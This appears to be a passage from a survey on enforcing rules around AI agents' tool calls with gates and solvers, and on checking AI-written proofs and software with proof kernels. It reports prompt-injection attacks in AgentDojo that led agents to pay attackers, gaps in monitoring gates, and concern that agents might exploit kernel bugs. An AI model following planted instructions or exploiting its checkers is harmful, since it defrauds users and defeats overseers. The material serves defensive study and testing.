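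Developers usually put the written policy in the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. This makes the model less likely to make a forbidden tool call, but if it makes one anyway, the program runs it. A gate would refuse the call, whatever the model had read or written.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured the difference on 200 tasks designed to get a model to use a tool outside its job. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

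| Model | No rule | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a program outside the model removed the forbidden tools from the list and a second check would have refused any call to them. The other figures probably overstate how often a current model would break such a rule in ordinary work, because they come from small models that had to choose a tool every time. In a separate test on 140 legitimate requests, removing the tools raised Llama's success from 74% to 82% but lowered Qwen's from 59% to 49%, although the gate never refused a permitted call.

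Even a low error rate matters in a long task. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves "about a 35% success rate". The correct figure is slightly higher:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368, or 37%

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. A gate's errors are not independent, because it returns the same decision for the same call in the same circumstances. If its rule is right, the gate decides correctly on all 1,000 steps, but if the rule is wrong, every decision that depends on it is wrong too.

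### How NOMOS compiles a written policy

Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS at a company called Corners. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. One sentence of the airline's policy is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler processes the document in four passes:

1. *Parse* splits the written policy into clauses.
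2. *Extract* has a language model propose rules for each clause. It does this five times.
3. *Resolve* checks each proposed rule against the list of tools, then repairs or rejects faulty ones. It also drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five attempts.
4. *Materialize* saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a record of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The model cannot write code of its own. It has to choose tools from the airline's list and conditions from a fixed vocabulary, which has 34 entries for the benchmark's three kinds of business. For the sentence about basic economy, the result is

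```
forbid update_reservation_flights while cabin_is_basic_economy
```

A person has to write the code that tests each condition, and that code is part of the trusted base. Yu and colleagues print every rule they enforced, but outsiders cannot inspect the code because Corners has not released it.

Some rules block a call while a condition holds, and others block it until a condition holds. Only the "until" rules still block the call when information about the condition is missing. A rule that requires confirmation blocks the call if there is no record of the customer's "yes", but the basic-economy rule lets the call through if there is no record of the cabin class. The compiler therefore defaults to the "until" form for confirmations and authorisations.

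The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so a statement by the agent that the customer has agreed has no effect. Each decision takes about three millionths of a second.

Using fixed code to interpret the customer's messages can also block legitimate calls. In one test, a user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, and the gate refused the call because "add" was not on its list of verbs that signal a requested change. The rule was sensible, but matching verbs against a list was too crude a way to apply it to ordinary language.

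### Rules that block their own solution

The shop's written policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start, by looking up an email address or a name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified. Those tools included the two that look customers up, so no conversation could have got past the start. A human employee would understand that the lookups were exempt, but a gate enforces the rule as written.

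To catch this error, NOMOS uses a table that lists the tools that can make each condition true. NOMOS removes those tools from the rule and leaves the rest in place.

| Defect in the proposed rule | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Identify the customer before looking the customer up | 0 | 4 |
| It demands approval for harmless lookups | Ask for a "yes" before checking a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
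| It needs information that the call doesn't contain | An insurance condition attached to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy it | Identification at an airline that has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers all tools when it should name some | A rule about compensation applied to everything | 11 | 2 |
| Total defective | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

Most of the sound proposals from the five attempts were duplicates, and the final gates had ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work.

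A stronger language model did not solve the problem. Of the 91 airline rules it proposed, six depended on information missing from the tool call, and another would have permanently blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

These checks establish that a rule can work, but not that it matches the written policy. In a trial with a telephone company, one clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one, and the rule passed every check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. In the conversations that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

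Replaying also misses some mistakes. The airline's policy lets basic-economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. But upgrades go through the same tool as flight changes, and the compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic-economy booking. Nothing flagged this mistake, which was also in the rule a person had written from the same policy for comparison.

The deadlock check also has a gap because NOMOS examines one rule at a time, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Finding such a pair requires checking all the rules together, which the solvers described later in this section can do.

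### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. They counted only tool calls that change something, such as a cancellation or a refund. The agent used Gemma 4 26B, an open model small enough to run on a company's own computers.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
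|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Calls that broke no rule | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent carried out only a third as many changes with the gate as without it. Most of the drop was in calls that broke a rule, as the number that broke no rule hardly changed, from 119 to 113. The agent therefore did not obey its rules merely by doing nothing, as the stalled steel mill program did.

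That reading depends on what counts as a violation. The written policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change. If a customer approves two changes with one "yes", the gate allows the first but requires another "yes" for the second, and the hand-written rules count making the second change without asking again as a violation. If one "yes" is enough for both, the violation rate without the gate was 36.8%, and about 223 of the 353 calls were legitimate. Under this lenient reading, the gate halved the number of legitimate changes. The policy's wording supports the strict reading, but many airline managers would accept the lenient one.

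The strict reading also has odd results. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the tool call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised and transferred them to a human.

The airline agent still completed more tasks with the gate. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. The gain in consistency is clearer, as the probability of completing the same task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%.

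This improvement comes partly from the choice of tasks. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 46.8% of its tasks with the gate and 22.8% without it. The gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, so at least 89 of its 117 successful conversations involved no change. Many of the airline tasks evidently have "change nothing" as the right answer, and a gate that blocks changes helps with those. An ordinary airline gets more customers with legitimate requests. The shop tasks probably reflect that situation better, and the gate made no clear difference to success on them.

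Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 fell under two clauses that were never made into rules, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. These violations count toward the first term of the four-part bound, which covers cases the rules omit. The operator gets no warning when a clause is missing, so Yu and colleagues needed an independent set of rules to find the omissions.

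Instead of a gate, a second language model could check each change. In the airline tests, a model that read the whole conversation before every change gave about the same task success, but it added 347 model calls and made conversations 74% longer. With a small local model as the checker, the agent was much less consistent than with the gate.

### Four gates written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used the same airline benchmark but wrote the gates themselves. Each gate is a short function that reads the proposed call and the airline's database, then allows or rejects the call. The agent used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model. Without gates, 78% of its failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

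With four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 250 conversations. In a repeat with three times as many conversations, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

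The gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked five candidates, four of which they kept, and counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call.

| What the gate checks | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| The agent has read the record it is changing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
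| Baggage changes and charges follow the rules | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| The booking is not basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was right every time and accounts for nearly all the improvement. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, each time refusing something the customer was entitled to. People wrote it from the same document, so people as well as language models have trouble turning English into rules. The last column is less reliable, because the uncertainty range around the main result spans 17 points and removing even the passenger gate, which made no mistakes, appeared to help.

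There is some evidence that gates also help stronger models. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 conversations. But the uncertainty range for that gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points, nobody has repeated the experiment, and the gates made results worse on three tasks.

Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates with access to the whole written policy and ran every test on the same 50 tasks. New tasks would be a better test. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each refusal, and they did not test the gates without these explanations.

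Similar gates did not help in the shop, where success on eight tasks fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a faulty gate rejected corrected requests. The shop's tools already refuse many forbidden changes, such as cancelling a delivered order, so a gate only duplicates those checks. When a tool can enforce a rule by itself, it is simplest to put the rule there. NOMOS reduced violations in the shop, but 84% of its refusals concerned the customer's confirmation, which depends on the conversation and not on the database.

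These gates are designed to let the call go ahead if they crash. That is reasonable in an experiment about completing tasks, but a gate that protects people or money should refuse the call and accept the interruption.

### What gates cost when the agent acts on what it reads

Customers of the simulated airline sometimes lie, but the documents the agent reads are trustworthy. Many real agents read emails and web pages that anyone could have written. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in such text, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. AgentDojo, a benchmark for this problem, pairs ordinary tasks with hidden instructions in four settings. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each setting and compiled it.

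| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Legitimate tasks, no gate | Legitimate tasks, gate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 5 points |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0 | 38 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 8 points |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 7.3% | 0 | 35 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 23 points |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0 | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 76 points |

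The legitimate tasks in the table ran with no attack present. The drops in task completion in travel and banking are small enough to be chance, and in travel the difference is a single task. The other two drops are too large to be chance, and on Slack the agent could do almost nothing with the gate in place.

The main rule in all four settings is that the agent may act only on targets the user has named, such as a payee, an email address or a channel. Banking also allows anyone the account holder has dealt with before. The rule works against hidden instructions because the user's request doesn't include the attacker's account or address. In banking, most people name the person they want to pay, so the rule seldom blocks a legitimate payment. But a typical Slack request is to "summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team". The agent has to find the article's address by reading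 messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's address, so the rule blocks both.

Repairing one rule for Slack made the agent more secure but less useful. The rule, part of the first compiled set, never took effect because it checked for a piece of information that most of the tools it covered don't use. With that defect, 14.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 12 of the 21 legitimate tasks. After the repair, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed three of the tasks.

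A gate could ask the user about an unfamiliar target instead of refusing. Each AgentDojo task is a single instruction with nobody available to answer questions, so its figures may overstate how much a gate would hinder an agent whose user is available. But Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that people who approve every action eventually start to miss things.

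The banking result also held with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. The model attempted the attacker's call about as often as Gemma had, and the gate blocked it every time. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model resisting the hidden instructions. These results still call for some caution because Yu and colleagues knew what the attacks aimed at when they wrote the policies for these settings, and they revised the banking policy once after seeing how it affected legitimate tasks.

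### Checking permissions with a solver

NOMOS checks its rules with simple comparisons of names. AWS and the chip company NVIDIA use solvers, which can check claims about every call a set of rules allows. AWS announced its service, Greenlight, in December 2026, and it is still in preview. According to CBINEWS, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, manuals and records of the agent's past behaviour. A solver checks the draft before it takes effect. A gateway outside the agent then enforces the rules on every tool call, and the agent cannot see or change them. The agent cannot use any tool or network address that nobody has approved. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the service checks the rules for gaps and conflicts.

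AWS already had a simpler gate of this kind in its agent platform, AgentCore, which checks each request against rules written in Cedar. AWS designed this language so that people can read the rules and solvers can analyse them. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt-level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* describes a typical use, in which a customer-service agent may grant refunds of up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a human.

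NVIDIA runs agents in sandboxes, which are environments with limited access to the outside. A supervisor program checks every request that leaves the sandbox and can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes to it. NVIDIA keeps passwords and other credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to a request only after the request passes these checks. A separate tool, the Policy Prover, uses formal logic to verify which permissions a set of rules grants.

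A useful question for such a solver is whether an edit has given the agent any new powers. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 to a customer whose identity it has verified. The shop decides to be stricter and changes the rule to "up to $50, or up to $80 for verified customers". Writing a for the amount in dollars and v for "the customer is verified", the rules are

old: a ≤ 100 and v

new: a ≤ 50, or (a ≤ 80 and v)

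The query is whether any a and v satisfy the new rule but not the old one. There are two ways to satisfy the new rule and two ways to fail the old one, which makes four combinations.

| Allowed by the new rule because | Refused by the old rule because | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 50 | a > 100 | no |
| a ≤ 50 | the customer is not verified | **yes** |
| a ≤ 80 and the customer is verified | a > 100 | no |
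| a ≤ 80 and the customer is verified | the customer is not verified | no |

The solver returns an example, such as a $50 refund to an unverified customer. The edit lowered both limits but accidentally dropped the identity check for small refunds. A tester who tried only verified customers would have missed this. If the shop changes the rule to "up to $80 for verified customers", only the last two combinations remain. Both are impossible, which proves that the new rule allows no refund of any amount that the old one refused.

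The shop can also ask the solver for calls that the old rule allowed and the new one refuses. The solver might give the example of a $90 refund to a verified customer. The shop can then see, before any customer complains, a useful action that the new rule would block.

### Two harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Some dangers appear only when an agent makes several calls. Permission to open customer records is harmless if an office agent can't send them anywhere, and permission to email any address is harmless if the agent has never seen anything confidential. An agent with both permissions can open a record and email it to a stranger, and a gate that checks each call separately will approve both steps.

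To find such combinations, a solver has to consider the order of calls. With ten tools, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 calls, far too many to try. But for this danger, the solver only needs to track whether the agent has opened a customer record yet, which leaves two states to examine, "no record opened" and "record opened". Opening a record leads from the first state to the second, where sending an outside email is forbidden. The solver reports the path to the violation, which is to open a record and then send an outside email.

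One remedy is a rule that blocks outside email once the agent has opened a record. The solver can then confirm that no order of calls leads to the forbidden event. To apply the rule, the gate has to track what happened earlier in the task, much as a shield tracks a machine's state. The rule also stops the agent from emailing the customer whose record it has opened, even when that is its job. The office could make an exception for the address in the record, but the protection would then depend on that address being correct.

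Greenlight searches every order in which an agent could call its tools, allows rules that depend on earlier events, and looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. CBINEWS reports that Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, considers this kind of analysis one of the main things Greenlight adds to older gates.

### What the proof leaves to people

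Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues at AWS (2026) write in *Prove It, Part 2* that translating business rules into logic can control an agent's actions "with full coverage". The coverage is full in one sense, since a solver considers every case that the formal rules can describe, but this doesn't ensure that the rules match the company's intentions. In Dickson's view, mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right rulebook.

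The telephone company's reversed rule, "Never send a payment request while a bill is overdue", would pass a consistency check because it contradicts nothing. Someone who knows the business would spot the mistake as soon as they saw the rule refuse a request for an overdue bill. Showing people concrete calls that a draft rule would allow or refuse therefore seems a better safeguard than asking them to approve formulas. It would probably also have exposed the error in the basic-economy rule, provided that one of the examples was a cabin upgrade.

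Some instructions can't be written as exact rules. Bellamkonda contrasts a limit on refunds, which a finance department can set in dollars, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which only a person can interpret. The security, legal and finance departments also have to agree on a rule before anyone can write it. Dickson notes that much of what a company actually does is known only to a few experienced employees or consists of exceptions that nobody has recorded.

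The proofs also rest on assumptions about the tools, and Dickson credits AWS with documenting these assumptions carefully. One is that a tool has done what it reports. If an identity check returns "verified" for the wrong person, a rule that depends on it will allow the wrong call. The solver has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a call supplies it, and it sometimes reaches no conclusion. Its permission check covers only the gateway that the user specifies, so the agent may still be able to reach its tools through another one. Complete mediation requires that every call pass through a gate that checks it, and a solver that analyses rules cannot establish this because it depends on how engineers have connected the whole system.

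### Permitted harm and poor work

A gate checks a call only against the conditions in its rules. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs, hidden instructions led the agent to pay someone in the account's transaction history. The written policy permits payments to people in that history, so the gate allowed them. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that links each payment to a request for that particular payment, but have not tested one.

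A gate on tool calls cannot prevent harm that involves no tool call. In the travel setting, five attacks succeeded despite the gate, and in four of them the agent only recommended something in its answer to the user. The gate also cannot stop an agent from giving a customer false information about a refund or dangerous advice about a medicine.

A gate also does not make the agent good at its job. An agent can book the wrong flight without breaking a rule, even when the passenger's details are correct, the customer has approved the booking and the card is valid. With the NOMOS gate in place, 131 of the 250 airline conversations still failed. Only three calls across all 250 broke a rule, so in at least 128 of the failures the agent had followed every rule that the researchers checked.

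## Proof checkers around AI-written proofs and software

In mathematics, a specification can cover the whole job, unlike the airline agents' rules, which covered only part of theirs. The statement of a theorem defines exactly what a proof must establish, and a small program called a proof kernel can check the proof step by step. The result of the check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

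### How a kernel checks a proof

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies write formal proofs in Lean, the language of the compression program in the first section. This Lean theorem states that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and lets p and q stand for any two statements. In the second line, h is a proof of "p and q", and the part after the colon is the claim. The third line is the proof. `h.right` is the second half of h, which proves q, and `h.left` is the first half, which proves p. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order given.

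The kernel works out that the third line proves "q and p" and compares this with the claim. If the author had written `And.intro h.left h.right`, the line would have proved "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected the proof. Longer proofs consist of an enormous number of such steps. The rest of Lean, including the tools that help people write proofs, can be faulty or even hostile as long as the kernel runs separately and checks everything itself.

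A kernel constrains a learned component more tightly than a shield or a gate can. It checks the complete proof, so it doesn't depend on a sensor or a classifier, and the model can use any method to search for the proof. In the four-part bound, the main remaining risks are that the kernel is faulty or that the statement being proved isn't what people meant.

The work of writing out every step limits how much can be checked this way. Thomas Hales spent more than a decade getting his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, through proof checkers. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem among the formalised results. Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that compiling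 the proof failed on an ordinary machine, which ran out of memory, but succeeded on one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

### When the kernel itself is wrong

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a false statement. A single one can be enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but it was bogus.

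*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel rewrites certain nested definitions in a simpler form before checking them. This rewriting dropped unused parts, so the kernel never checked them, and a proof could hide a nonsensical expression in them. A second checker, nanoda, did examine those parts but had an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed that bug a week earlier, but the version that checked the disproof was out of date. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a short example of the fault.

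Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed kernels that contain too much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem described several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, found with help from an AI system at OpenAI. Nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having if people keep it up to date.

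A stronger remedy is to verify the checker. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote con-leche, a Lean kernel with a proof of consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. However, the official kernel checked this proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce that dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

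In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians ran it through the new checker, con-leche. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to, though some people fear that agents will do this instead of the mathematics.

### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

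Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced a formal proof in Lean that it is. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then spent weeks on a question that could not be settled by running Lean's proof checker.

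On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement with the standard ones. They were also checking that the formal version agreed with the written one, whose 1,147 pages they were withholding, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

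The comparison showed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was, as Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of 25 November, "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills. This is an easy mistake to make. For instance, a theory of particles that never interact satisfies many of the general axioms of quantum field theory, so a theorem that guaranteed only those axioms would not show that a theory describes the strong force. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on, another fault that kernels do not check for.

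The polynomial Hirsch conjecture needed much less interpretation. It concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner to another of a shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. In a cube, three edges are always enough. The conjecture was that the number needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. Gil Kalai ran an open online project on it in 2010, and his *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. The counterexamples are far beyond anything an engineer would meet. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, gives the smallest one's dimension as 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a figure she got from an AI.

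Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Corners, edges and sides have standard definitions, so her trust is reasonable if someone has read the formal statement. A Lean file alone would not be enough. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with such code in October doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

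Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this error because they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

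Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has now produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what it proves, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) calls the result of such shortcuts "semantic debt", in which people build new theorems on definitions whose meaning nobody has reviewed while the library still compiles.

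The kernel's check also covers only the formal proof, not the written one that mathematicians read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow and finds that they don't correspond. The formal proof can be valid and still provide no evidence for the written argument. The paper also proves that no computer program can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case. This doesn't prevent experts from checking one theorem, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

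### What people proved about seL4

Programmers can use the same method to verify software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. (It has nothing to do with a proof kernel.) It controls which programs may use which parts of memory and which may send each other messages. Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed the main proof in 2009. It establishes that

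behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The specification permits everything the 8,700 lines of C can do. It does not allow crashes, endless loops or writing past the end of a block of memory, so the proof rules these out. Later proofs showed that the specification enforces its access rules, so a program cannot change data without permission. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, where it no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

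From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested software of this kind on vehicles. At the start, professional testers easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software, writing much of the flight code in languages whose compilers rule out memory errors, and the testers could no longer break in.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, was a harder case because engineers could not rewrite all of its software. They ran the mission computer's software on top of seL4 and used it to isolate an ordinary Linux system that handled the camera. The testers had control of that Linux system and six weeks to break out of it. They could crash it but could not reach the rest of the computer or disturb the flight.

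The proof mattered because it confined the damage to the camera software, which was as vulnerable as before. Six weeks of failed attacks would be modest evidence by themselves. They are much more convincing alongside a proof that covers every possible program in the Linux partition, because the testers were in effect looking for mistakes in the proof's assumptions.

### How far AI cuts the cost

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is roughly four hours per line of C. Designing and writing the code took a little over two person-years, or about half an hour per line. Few companies will pay eight times the cost of designing and writing their software to have it proved correct, which is why verified software has mostly stayed small.

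Language models have changed this quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications, mostly of short programs, and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language in which a solver fills in much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports a newer test in which three models annotated C programs with formal conditions in a single attempt, and a tool then verified 83 to 95% of them. These percentages are hard to interpret because the models chose the conditions themselves, and a condition that requires little of the program is easy to verify.

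Engineers at Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, tested AI agents on the Isolette, a standard exercise for verification tools. The Isolette is a newborn incubator whose thermostat must keep the air within a safe temperature range. *Toward Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, by Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, reports that an agent given the team's guidance rules went from requirements in English to fully verified code in 25 minutes, using about 4 million tokens. Agents without the rules failed after 33 minutes and nearly 19 million tokens. Experts had prepared the rules beforehand, and the 25 minutes don't include their time.

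Con-leche is better evidence because it is a complicated program that people use. Breitner began his first design with Claude on 30 July 2026, abandoned it after some weeks, and had con-leche in the official Lean release by 15 October. The work took him less than a quarter of a person-year, even if he did nothing else in those eleven weeks. Another verified Lean checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, has taken years. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution, since con-leche's proof follows Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory, and Breitner is one of the few people who could have supervised the work.

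None of these projects reports human hours per line, so they can't be compared directly with seL4. Their results suggest that writing the proof is no longer the largest part of the work for programs of moderate size, though someone still has to decide what to prove.

### Where verified systems still failed

Most bugs in verified programs are outside what was proved. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three verified distributed systems, 11 were in unproved code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The same pattern appeared a decade later in lean-zip, the compression program from the first section, which AI agents mostly wrote.

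The software that displays a result can also be unproved. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with the ticks that normally mark a checked proof. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, traces it to a bug in the function that Lean uses to extract parts of a text. Although Ilunga stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel, the ticks would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

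Other failures come from assumptions about the world outside the program. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory they were not permitted to access. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor enforces memory permissions, so proving more about the C code would not have helped. The developers had to add a workaround for the affected chips. Aircraft software might fail in a similar way if its specification assumes that sensor readings are always current and a sensor freezes at its last reading.

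Engineers can reduce these two sources of failure by verifying more of the surrounding code or testing assumptions about the processor. Errors in the specification are harder to reduce, because the proof still succeeds even though the program does the wrong thing.

### Getting intent into a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) begins with a seemingly clear request to remove the duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects 1, 3, 4. A language model will usually write code for the first reading without asking. If it also wrote a specification for that reading and proved that the code meets it, the second person would have a verified program that doesn't do what they wanted.

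Expert review doesn't reliably catch such errors. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

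Lahiri and colleagues developed an automatic test for this weakness. It takes an example with a known answer, changes that answer to produce wrong ones, and counts how many of them the specification rejects. In one example, the inputs are the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the right answer is [2, 3].

| Wrong answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |
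| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

On these four invented answers, the original scores 50% and the correction 100%. The test takes little effort to run, and it can run before anyone has written the program. But it needs examples with known correct answers, which have to come from someone who knows what the program is for. According to Lahiri, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

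He proposes asking the user small, concrete questions. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, then shows the user one possible result and asks whether it is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short exercises, but the approach resembles the best safeguard for compiled written policies, showing people particular calls that a rule would allow or refuse. It would be harder to apply to Yang–Mills theory, where only a few people could answer the questions.

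### Why a proof about the software says nothing about the model's judgement

Verification can cover the software that runs an AI model as well as the software a model writes. Suppose engineers prove that a program computes a neural network exactly:

for all parameters θ and all inputs x, output = N(θ, x)

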